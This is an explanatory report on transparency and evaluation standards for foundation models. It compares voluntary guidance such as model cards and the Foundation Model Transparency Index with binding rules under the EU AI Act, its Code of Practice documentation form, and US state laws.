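# Transparency and evaluation standards for foundation models: voluntary guidance and binding rules

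## What is disclosed, to whom, and under what obligation

Transparency and evaluation standards for foundation models set out what developers should disclose, document and test. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, such as summarising contracts, writing software and answering customers' complaints. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. Researchers and civil-society groups proposed many of the standards. Some have since become law in the European Union and in American states, some were weakened in the process, and others remain voluntary.

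Voluntary guidance means a recommendation, index, template or pledge that no authority can enforce as such. A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce with penalties. Several important documents don't fit neatly into either category.

### Why outsiders cannot see how a developer built a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes the stages of making a model. Developers collect text, images and other material from across the internet and filter it. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects the next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further for particular uses and build it into a product. GPT-5, for example,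 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access.

Outsiders can see almost none of a model's development history in the finished product. ChatGPT users see only its answers. Researchers who download an open model's weights can count the numbers in them, but cannot tell from those numbers which books or websites went into training, how much computing power the developer used, or which safety tests the model failed along the way. Most people cannot afford to repeat the work to find out, since building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading companies also run internal models that are more capable than the ones they release, and outsiders cannot query those at all.

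A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the questions, which makes its score hard to interpret. Train-test overlap is the share of a test's questions that were in the training data, and calculating it properly requires access to that data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found that none adequately disclosed this overlap.

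Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information about their training data. Bengio and colleagues list intellectual property, competitive advantage and security, but add that withholding it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. This information also matters for safety. Researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, so an auditor who cannot find out what the developer filtered lacks useful evidence about what the model can do.

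### What the word "transparency" covers

People use "transparency" to mean three things. Documentation describes the model's size, data, licence and intended uses. Evaluation reports what tests found. Disclosure of company practice explains which dangers the developer looks for, who decides on a release, and what happens when a test goes badly.

The usual disclosure documents are model cards and safety frameworks. A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and states its intended uses, test results and limits; some companies call a longer version a system card. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

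Different kinds of disclosure have to be checked in different ways. An auditor can compare documentation with the company's own records. To check a test result, an outside evaluator (a person or organisation independent of the developer) has to rerun the test, or at least know the questions and the scoring. Reading a company's safety framework does not show whether the company follows it, because that depends on meetings and decisions inside the company. A company may also disclose one kind of information well and another badly. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little about method for others to reproduce them. They also found that training data and computing power were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

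### Who receives the information

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose different information to regulators, downstream developers and the public. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, requires them to keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must give a separate set of information to downstream developers, the companies that build products on another company's model. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Regulators must keep the information they obtain confidential.

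The EU's AI Office can obtain a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, but a company building on the model may never see that figure. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy), the list of what regulators may request, includes training compute, training time and energy consumption. *Annex XII* (the European Commission's edition), the list for downstream developers, includes none of these, and the public summary covers only training content. The figure also affects which rules apply to a model. Above 10^25 operations, EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and therefore "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26.

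Downstream developers receive information so that they can understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own legal duties. They can probably do both without knowing the training compute, and they could not easily estimate it. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, presents two ways of estimating compute, one from the hardware and one from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Annex XII lists the number of parameters among the information for downstream developers, but the number of data points appears only in Annex XI.

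For some models, the figure may not be on file anywhere outside the company. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, need not prepare either set of documents unless the model has systemic risk. They can disclose the figure voluntarily and later stop. Wan and colleagues record that AI21 Labs disclosed a figure of 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024 and none in 2025.

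California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and the largest developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, AGORA's copy). The law does not require separate documentation for downstream developers, and the public report need not include training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that another state law, AB 2013, requires public disclosure about training data.

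### From research proposal to statute

Several kinds of instrument fall between an academic's suggestion and an act of parliament, and they differ in who writes them and what a company risks by ignoring them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Research proposal, such as the original idea of model cards | Academics, company researchers or civil-society groups | Nothing |
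| Public index, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers, who choose the criteria and score the companies | A low score and perhaps bad press |
| Company pledge, such as a safety framework | The company, sometimes in talks with a government | Criticism, unless a law attaches a penalty |
| Government framework, such as the US AI Risk Management Framework | A public agency | Nothing directly |
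| Code of practice under the AI Act | Experts, companies and civil society, in a process that the AI Office runs | The company must show in another way that it obeys the law |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The company loses a legal presumption that it complies |
| Statute | A legislature | Fines or civil penalties |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, issued the US framework. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes it as voluntary guidance for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, so companies may follow all, some or none of it.

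Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, but the duties in Article 53 bind them either way. Signatories may rely on the Code to show that they meet those duties, while a company that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A harmonised standard has a stronger effect, because a company that follows one is presumed to conform on every point the standard covers. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as helping companies while outside bodies develop the technical standards.

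Voluntary pledges can also become binding. Under Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, a large developer in California that fails to comply with its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company still decides much of what it commits to in the framework.

The force of a recommendation also depends on who issues it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a "should" as enforceable when the body behind it holds enforcement powers, because a company has more reason to follow its regulator's advice than a professor's. Half of the twenty jurisdictions surveyed have no binding AI instrument of their own. Only six of the 101 instruments are detailed rules that an agency or ministry made under a statute, specifying what a general duty means for companies in practice.

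### Four routes from guidance into law

Legislators may copy the content of voluntary guidance into law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, and convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly says that SB 53, a narrower bill, "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index into the AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress, though this is the index team's own account of its influence.

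A law may instead refer to an outside document, so that following the document counts as obeying the law. The AI Act does this with codes of practice and harmonised standards. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate federal guidance on reporting safety incidents. A developer that declares it will follow that guidance satisfies the state's reporting rules to the extent that it does so, and departing from the guidance becomes a violation of state law. Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbour. This report calls it a compliance safe harbour to distinguish it from a researcher safe harbour, which is a promise by a developer, or a legal rule, that good-faith safety researchers will not face lawsuits or bans.

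Sometimes the people who wrote the guidance help draft the rules. The AI Act opens the drafting of codes of practice to civil society, industry and academia (Springlex's copy of *Article 56 Codes of practice*). Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, two of the researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which cites the index's 2024 scores as evidence that developers are opaque.

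In the remaining route, companies adopt a practice and the law then makes it compulsory. In the findings that open SB 53 in AGORA's copy, the legislature states that the major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily, and that mandatory reporting was necessary because not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Legislators who codify existing practice can be fairly sure that companies can comply, but the law then starts from whatever the companies found acceptable.

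### The case for voluntary guidance

Lawyers often call voluntary guidance "soft law", which *Soft law 2.0* defines as programs that set substantive expectations but are not directly enforceable by governments. Its best-known advantage is speed. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Compute thresholds, for example, made sense when models improved mainly through larger training runs, but developers now also get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and a threshold for training compute does not count that. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant concedes that soft law is far from perfect but defends it as the least bad choice.

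Expertise is another reason to use soft law. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* argues that no government could sensibly staff agencies to write and supervise rules for every industry that uses AI, whereas companies, academics and civil-society groups can each contribute what they know. This argument is more persuasive for the many uses of AI than for foundation models, which only a small number of companies build at the frontier. The point about expertise still applies to foundation models, because those companies know things about their models that no regulator does.

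Voluntary guidance is also easier to correct than binding rules. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* calls soft law a "living laboratory" for testing transparency requirements or audits before they become law. Such testing works only if someone observes the results, and Bengio and colleagues find that evidence on how well risk-management practices work in the real world remains limited.

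### The case for binding rules

A law applies even to companies that would never disclose voluntarily. Marchant, who favours soft law, concedes in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the "good guys" comply with it and the "bad guys" do not, and that vague wording makes it hard to tell them apart. IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency in the 2025 index, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency.

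*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises voluntary schemes because the companies design the commitments, define the risks and select the criteria for judging themselves. A regulator can demand documents and punish false statements, but legal force alone does not make a claim checkable. The Joint Research Centre's collection discusses the difficulty of verifying the training runs that developers declare, and the greater difficulty of verifying those they do not. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the three American state laws on frontier models, only that of Illinois requires an annual independent audit.

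Companies can revise their commitments quickly and on their own, while changing a statute requires a public vote by legislators. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) also warns that voluntary cooperation with a government's aims depends on political continuity. Statutes can still change. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an EU regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the AI Act from 27 July 2026. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

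### The main laws by date

- 1 August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force; its duties for developers of general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* confirms.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom signs California's AB 2013, on public documentation of training data.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).
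- 27 March 2026: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the final version of New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, effective 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

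## Model cards and the European documentation form

In 2018 researchers proposed the datasheet, which describes a dataset, and the model card, which describes a trained model. They were responding to commercial software that worked well for some groups of people and badly for others. Many later schemes borrow from both documents.

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no such custom, so people who trained a model on someone else's data often knew little about what was in it. Gebru and colleagues mention three commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified as many as 33% of darker-skinned women.

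In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer seven groups of questions: why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected the data, how they cleaned and labelled it, what the dataset should and shouldn't be used for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. The questions cover whether the people in the data consented, whether they could be identified, and how much computing power, money and energy the collection took. Creators should read the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans.

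Gebru and colleagues tested their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. After hearing from outside lawyers, they stopped asking about compliance and instead asked factual questions that would let a reader judge it.

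### What a model card contains

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document of one or two pages for the model itself. It has nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, version, type and licence
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors that may change performance, such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph
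- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The quantitative analyses matter most, because the developer uses them to break results down by group and by combinations of groups. In Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a program that detects smiles, the program was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled anyone else that way. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference. Their second sample card covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity. An early version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better.

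"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed model cards for a wide readership. Programmers could use them to choose between models, policymakers to see how a system might fail, and people harmed by a model to seek a remedy.

Because training data might be proprietary, Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to give only basic details about it. The sample card for the toxicity program does this. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and suggested outside audits as well.

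Both ideas caught on. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each paper and notes that Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, has adopted model cards. But the sections Mitchell and colleagues cared about most, on evaluation and limitations, are often missing or incomplete, according to *MetaGAI* (2026), which cites an analysis of a large number of cards. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) reports that the cards it examined never discuss trade-offs, such as the one between accuracy and fairness.

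The template may explain some of this. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the guidance for model cards is older than today's general-purpose models and centres on traditional evaluation. Unlike a single-task model such as a smile detector, a foundation model has an open-ended number of tasks, too many to report results by group for each on two pages.

### The Partnership on AI's guidance

The Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, adapted these ideas to foundation models. In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a developer selects a type of model and a type of release and receives a matching list of practices. The baseline includes a public "key ingredient list", which can cover training compute, parameters, architecture and the approach to training data. Even a narrow model with openly available weights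 should have one. Developers should also publish their testing methods, results and limitations. The guidance recommends separate documentation for downstream developers and lists model cards and datasheets among the formats to follow.

The organisation then checked what governments were asking for. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024) compared eight frameworks, including the EU AI Act, the US AI Risk Management Framework and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. It found that they broadly agreed on the subjects developers should document but gave very little guidance on what a finished document should look like. The Hiroshima code, for instance, calls for transparency reports with "meaningful information" but does not define the phrase. Only the AI Act contained detailed binding rules.

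Howell and Ifayemi wanted governments to build on model cards and datasheets and warned them against agreeing on a "lowest common denominator". They thought even the AI Act lacked practical detail, which the Code of Practice was supposed to supply.

### What Article 53 and its annexes require

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation for regulators under Article 53(1)(a), and Annex XII sets them for the documentation for downstream developers under Article 53(1)(b). Both annexes cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence, and the type and provenance of the data. Annex XII also covers practical matters, such as the maximum input size and how the model works with outside hardware and software. Annex XI covers development in more detail, so regulators can ask for compute and energy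 figures, and also why the developer made its main design choices, how it obtained the data and how it looked for bias.

Article 53(1)(a) requires the documentation of every covered model to include "the results of its evaluation". But Annex XI, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists evaluation results only in its second section, which applies to models with systemic risk. The Code follows the annex, although one could argue that the Article governs and the annex only sets a minimum.

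### How the Code came about and who signed it

Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that independent experts wrote the Code in a process with nearly 1,000 participants. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* dates the proposal to 14 November 2024 and the final text to 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

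Nuria Oliver co-chaired the working group on transparency. Its vice-chair, Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Foundation Model Transparency Index, had spent years pressing for public disclosure before he helped write the European rules. Their choices were limited, however, because the Act had already specified who would receive the documents.

The text was still changing in the last months of drafting. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), the March 2025 version, had companies answer downstream developers "in a timely manner", while the final text gives them 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. But the final text shortens the time companies must keep old versions of their documentation, which originally ran until ten years after a model's withdrawal from the market and now ends ten years after its launch. The final form also merges the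 draft's separate fields for how a developer dealt with harmful data and with personal data.

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for developers whose models carry systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and it promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

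The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. As of January 2026, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

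### The form, field by field

The Transparency chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form. Signatories need not use the form, but they must record all the information it asks for. Tick boxes show whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. The table follows the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, with related fields grouped together.

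| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of developer and model, release dates, any earlier model it modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof of authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint of the file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design specifications, with the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
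| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum output size | No | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Distribution channels | Those in use in the EU | Those in use in the EU | Those open to them |
| Licence | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type of licence |
| Other released assets, such as data or code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptable-use policy, intended uses, suitable kinds of AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
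| Tools, hardware and software for integration | No | No | Yes |
| Training process and reasons for the main choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type and provenance of data, and how the developer cleaned it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data, and its general scope | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of data points | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Measures against unsuitable data and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
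| Training time | Days and chip-days | A range | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| How the developer measured compute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy for training, and how the developer measured it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute for a sample task after training, and how the developer measured it | Yes | Yes | No |

The form has no column for the public. The developer prepares the first two columns and keeps them on file until the AI Office requests them, either for its own work or on behalf of a national authority. Downstream developers can request the items in their column directly from signatories, who must supply them and publish a contact address for such requests.

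In places the form gives readers less information than the annexes suggest. Annex XII lists the number of parameters, but the form gives downstream developers only a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. Annex XI lists the technical means for integrating a model, but the form does not mark that item as information for the AI Office. The Office can still request additional information it needs for its tasks, so the gaps limit what companies prepare in advance more than what the Office can eventually obtain.

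### A worked example

Suppose that a company called Norrby sells online access to Heron, a text model for handling customer complaints. Heron has 40 billion parameters, and Norrby trained it on 6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (4.0 × 10^10) × (6.0 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 operations

The model's training compute was about a seventh of the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Training took 42 days on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips and used 1,200 megawatt-hours of electricity.

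Norrby also tested Heron, which correctly sorted 96% of complaints written by native speakers and 81% of those written by others. In a separate safety test, it sometimes gave dangerous advice about mixing household chemicals. Norrby never checked how many of the test questions were in Heron's training data.

| Information about Heron | Model card, for the public | Form, for the AI Office on request | Form, for downstream developers |
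|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by group | 96% and 81% | No field | No field |
| Uses to avoid | "Not for medical advice" | The same | The same |
| Parameters | 40 billion, if Norrby chooses | 4.0 × 10^10 | 15 to 50 billion |
| Data sources | Basic details, if Norrby chooses | Web crawling and licensed text, with selection methods | Web crawling and licensed text |
| Training tokens | Optional | 6.0 × 10^12 | Nothing |
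| Training compute | No field | 1.4 × 10^24 | Nothing |
| Training time | No field | 42 days; about 40,000 chip-days | Nothing |
| Energy for training | No field | 1,200 MWh | Nothing |
| Result of the chemicals test | Only if Norrby is candid | No field | No field |
| Train-test overlap | No field | No field | No field |

A national authority would get rougher figures: compute of about 10^24 operations and a training time of one to three months.

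By default, then, the chemicals result and the fact that Norrby never measured the overlap may reach nobody. The 81% figure reaches people only through the model card, which the AI Act does not require Norrby to publish. Oliver and Bommasani do provide for a downstream developer, such as a bank that wants to build a complaints service on Heron, to request extra information if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to trade secrets. But the bank would have to think of asking about non-native speakers, and the main purpose of a model card was to tell people about problems they had not thought of.

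If Heron had been trained with seven times the compute, EU law would have presumed that it posed systemic risk, and Norrby would have had to document its evaluations for the AI Office as well, under the Code's safety chapter.

### Did the form turn model cards into law?

The European documentation form keeps the model card's descriptive sections almost intact: who made the model, which version it is, what licence it has, and what people should and shouldn't use it for. It omits most of the sections about performance. The form covers the origin and size of the testing data, but has no field for metrics, results, or differences between groups of people.

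The form draws at least as much on the datasheet as on the model card. Its eight fields on data, which cover provenance, selection, cleaning and bias, match questions that Gebru and colleagues wrote in 2018. This improves on the model card, where a developer could write "proprietary" and give no details. A company that relies on the form has to tell the AI Office how it obtained its data and how it screened out illegal material.

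Compute and energy are the main additions. The datasheet included a question about the computing and energy used to collect a dataset, but neither 2018 proposal had a field for what it took to train a model. The Partnership on AI later included compute in its key ingredient list, and the AI Act then made both compute and energy compulsory for models that are not exempt. The energy figure is still the weaker of the two, because developers choose their own method of measurement until the Commission adopts a common one, and may enter "N/A" if a hardware or cloud supplier withholds information they need. A study for the Commission is developing a measurement framework, and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study's consultation has ended.

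The biggest change is in who reads the document. Confidentiality probably made the extra detail possible, because a company will more readily give its training compute to two significant figures to an official who must keep it secret than to its competitors. But it also means that a journalist cannot compare two companies' forms, a rival researcher cannot spot a figure that looks wrong, and someone harmed by a model cannot use the form to support a complaint. Signatories are "encouraged to consider" publishing the information, but they face no consequences if they decline.

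The Act explains most of this difference. It treats a foundation model rather like a component in a supply chain, requiring documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. For the public, Article 53 requires only a summary of training content. Bommasani's index and the Code therefore cover rather different things, even though he worked on both. Tech Policy Press' *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* describes an earlier comparison in which researchers checked six laws, drafts and voluntary codes against the index's 100 indicators. Each policy required between five and 30 of them, and the AI Act also contained some requirements the index lacked.

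### The exemption for open models

Open-source developers whose models carry no systemic risk are exempt from this documentation if their licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and if they publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

The exemption partly makes sense for downstream developers, because they can download the model, test it on their own customers' complaints and count its parameters exactly, which they can't do with Heron. It also spares universities and hobbyists requirements they might not be able to meet. But weights don't show how a model was developed, so a bank that builds on an open model may know less about its data and energy use than one that builds on a closed model. The AI Office also has no documentation file to request.

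Some exempt developers publish far more than the form would require. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, released the training code, documentation of the datasets and intermediate versions of the weights, according to Swisscom (2025). The uneven model cards on Hugging Face suggest that many others do much less. A narrower exemption could have excused open developers from the fields that anyone can check from the weights but kept the fields on data and energy, since releasing the weights seems to reveal little about either.

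### Objections from companies and from their critics

Companies' first worry about disclosure is that it will reveal their secrets. Gebru and colleagues had already acknowledged that a datasheet could expose proprietary information and create legal risks. The form addresses this by limiting each reader to the level of detail that reader is supposed to need, and officials must protect the information they receive. Leaks are still possible, but rival developers, who are the most likely to exploit a training recipe, have no right to see it.

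Meta objected to the Code as a whole. When the company refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. There is little support for the second claim in the Transparency chapter. The chapter adds some procedure, such as the 14-day limit, but most of the form's fields come from the annexes, and the form is less demanding on parameters and test results than a strict reading of the Act. Meta has a better case on uncertainty, since even a signatory that follows the whole Code has no guarantee that it complies with the Act.

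Some of the experts whom Howell and Ifayemi consulted feared that a duty to document certain kinds of personal data might conflict with the privacy rule that companies should hold as little of it as possible. There were similar worries about copyright material, and the experts disagreed about how serious the problem was. The final form avoids the most serious version of it, because developers describe how they looked for personal data but need not list what they found.

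The recommended lengths of the form's written answers add up to about 3,000 words, several times the length of the 2018 model card. Writing that much is still a small task for any company that can afford to train a foundation model and has kept decent records.

Critics outside the companies complain instead that too little information reaches the people these systems affect. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, warns that poor documentation shifts the burden of assessing risk from the developer to the institution that adopts the model. A defender of the form could reply that one well-informed regulator is worth more than thousands of readers with a superficial two-page card, though this depends on how often the AI Office requests the documentation. The defender could add that companies remain free to publish, but that argument looks weak given that Partnership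 on AI's *Transparency Through Documentation* describes existing industry practice as inconsistent, incomplete and lacking standardisation.

The form also covers little of what happens after release, with no field for how many people use a model, what they use it for or what has gone wrong. The Partnership on AI now tracks such disclosures separately. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes the Partnership's review of how 13 developers publicly document usage, incidents and effects on society.

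Public buyers have still found a use for the form. The MÖVE team turned the Code's requirements into a checklist and scores models' documentation against it. This gives developers that want German government customers a commercial reason to publish information that the Code only encourages them to consider publishing.

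## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only what companies disclose to the public, unlike the European documentation form, which is for officials and business customers. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT launched the index in October 2023 and have since published three editions, each scoring major developers out of 100.

### How the scoring works

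A company's score is the number of yes answers to 100 questions, called indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens once people use it. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company earns as much for publishing its terms of use as for publishing the computing power behind its final training run.

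Companies earn points for disclosing information, regardless of its content. For example, one indicator is whether a company states its policy on legal action against outsiders who test its model in good faith. As the indicator is worded, a company could earn the point even if its policy allowed such action.

The team contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition. Seven wrote reports on their own practices, covering all 100 indicators. The team compiled reports on six more from public documents, with help from an AI agent. The agent found material the human searchers had missed but also returned irrelevant results. Most of the other companies declined. One company said that it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said that its staff were too busy.

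Two members of the team scored every item independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 items and discussed the other 138 until they reached a consensus. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to send a first reply. According to Wan and colleagues, companies clarified or corrected an average of 19 answers at this stage, and the average score rose by almost ten points. A company that responds to its draft scores will therefore probably score higher than an equally open company that doesn't.

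### Results of the three editions

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The December 2025 edition is the latest on the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
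| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Index team |

The averages for 2023 and 2024 also include developers that the team did not score in 2025, such as Microsoft and Stability AI.

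IBM earned all 34 upstream points in 2025, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much their flagship models cost to build. IBM put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, but none scored above 32.

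### How much did transparency decline?

The team's university announced the latest results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because they come from different companies answering different questions.

Nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and produced the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones, in several cases to make them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically worked on after pre-training.

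The companies changed too. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of six points, compared with 17 for the overall average. The rest of the overall fall comes from the change in companies, as the four newcomers averaged less than 22, while the five that dropped out had averaged a little over 60.

In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers that the team contacted wrote their own reports, compared with seven of 23 in 2025. The company-written reports of 2025 averaged 54 points and the team-written ones 25. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because companies included information that no outsider could have found, though secretive companies are probably also less willing to write a report. On six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as open weights or a change log, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the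 others 3.5.

Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the other seven companies in both editions, five scored lower in 2025. IBM gained 31 points and Meta lost 29, but the average for the seven fell by only two points, on a harder test, so it is hard to call this a collapse across the industry.

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in how the team collected information. It searched the web for the first edition but asked companies to report for the second. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) found that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The public still gained information, because the team published the companies' reports.

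Better evidence of a decline comes from individual answers to questions whose subject stayed the same. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of computing power for GPT-4, but in 2025 it did not name a provider for o3. AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data for one model but gave no figure for its next flagship. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Stricter scoring cannot explain these omissions. They concern later models, though, and OpenAI did not retract what it had published about GPT-4.

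One of Wan and colleagues' examples of reduced transparency is doubtful. Meta once reported using 16,000 A100 chips. In 2025 it instead reported 7.38 million hours of computation on H100 chips, without saying how many chips it used. The team lists this as a partial loss, but chip-hours are more useful for estimating training compute, because a count of chips does not show how long they ran.

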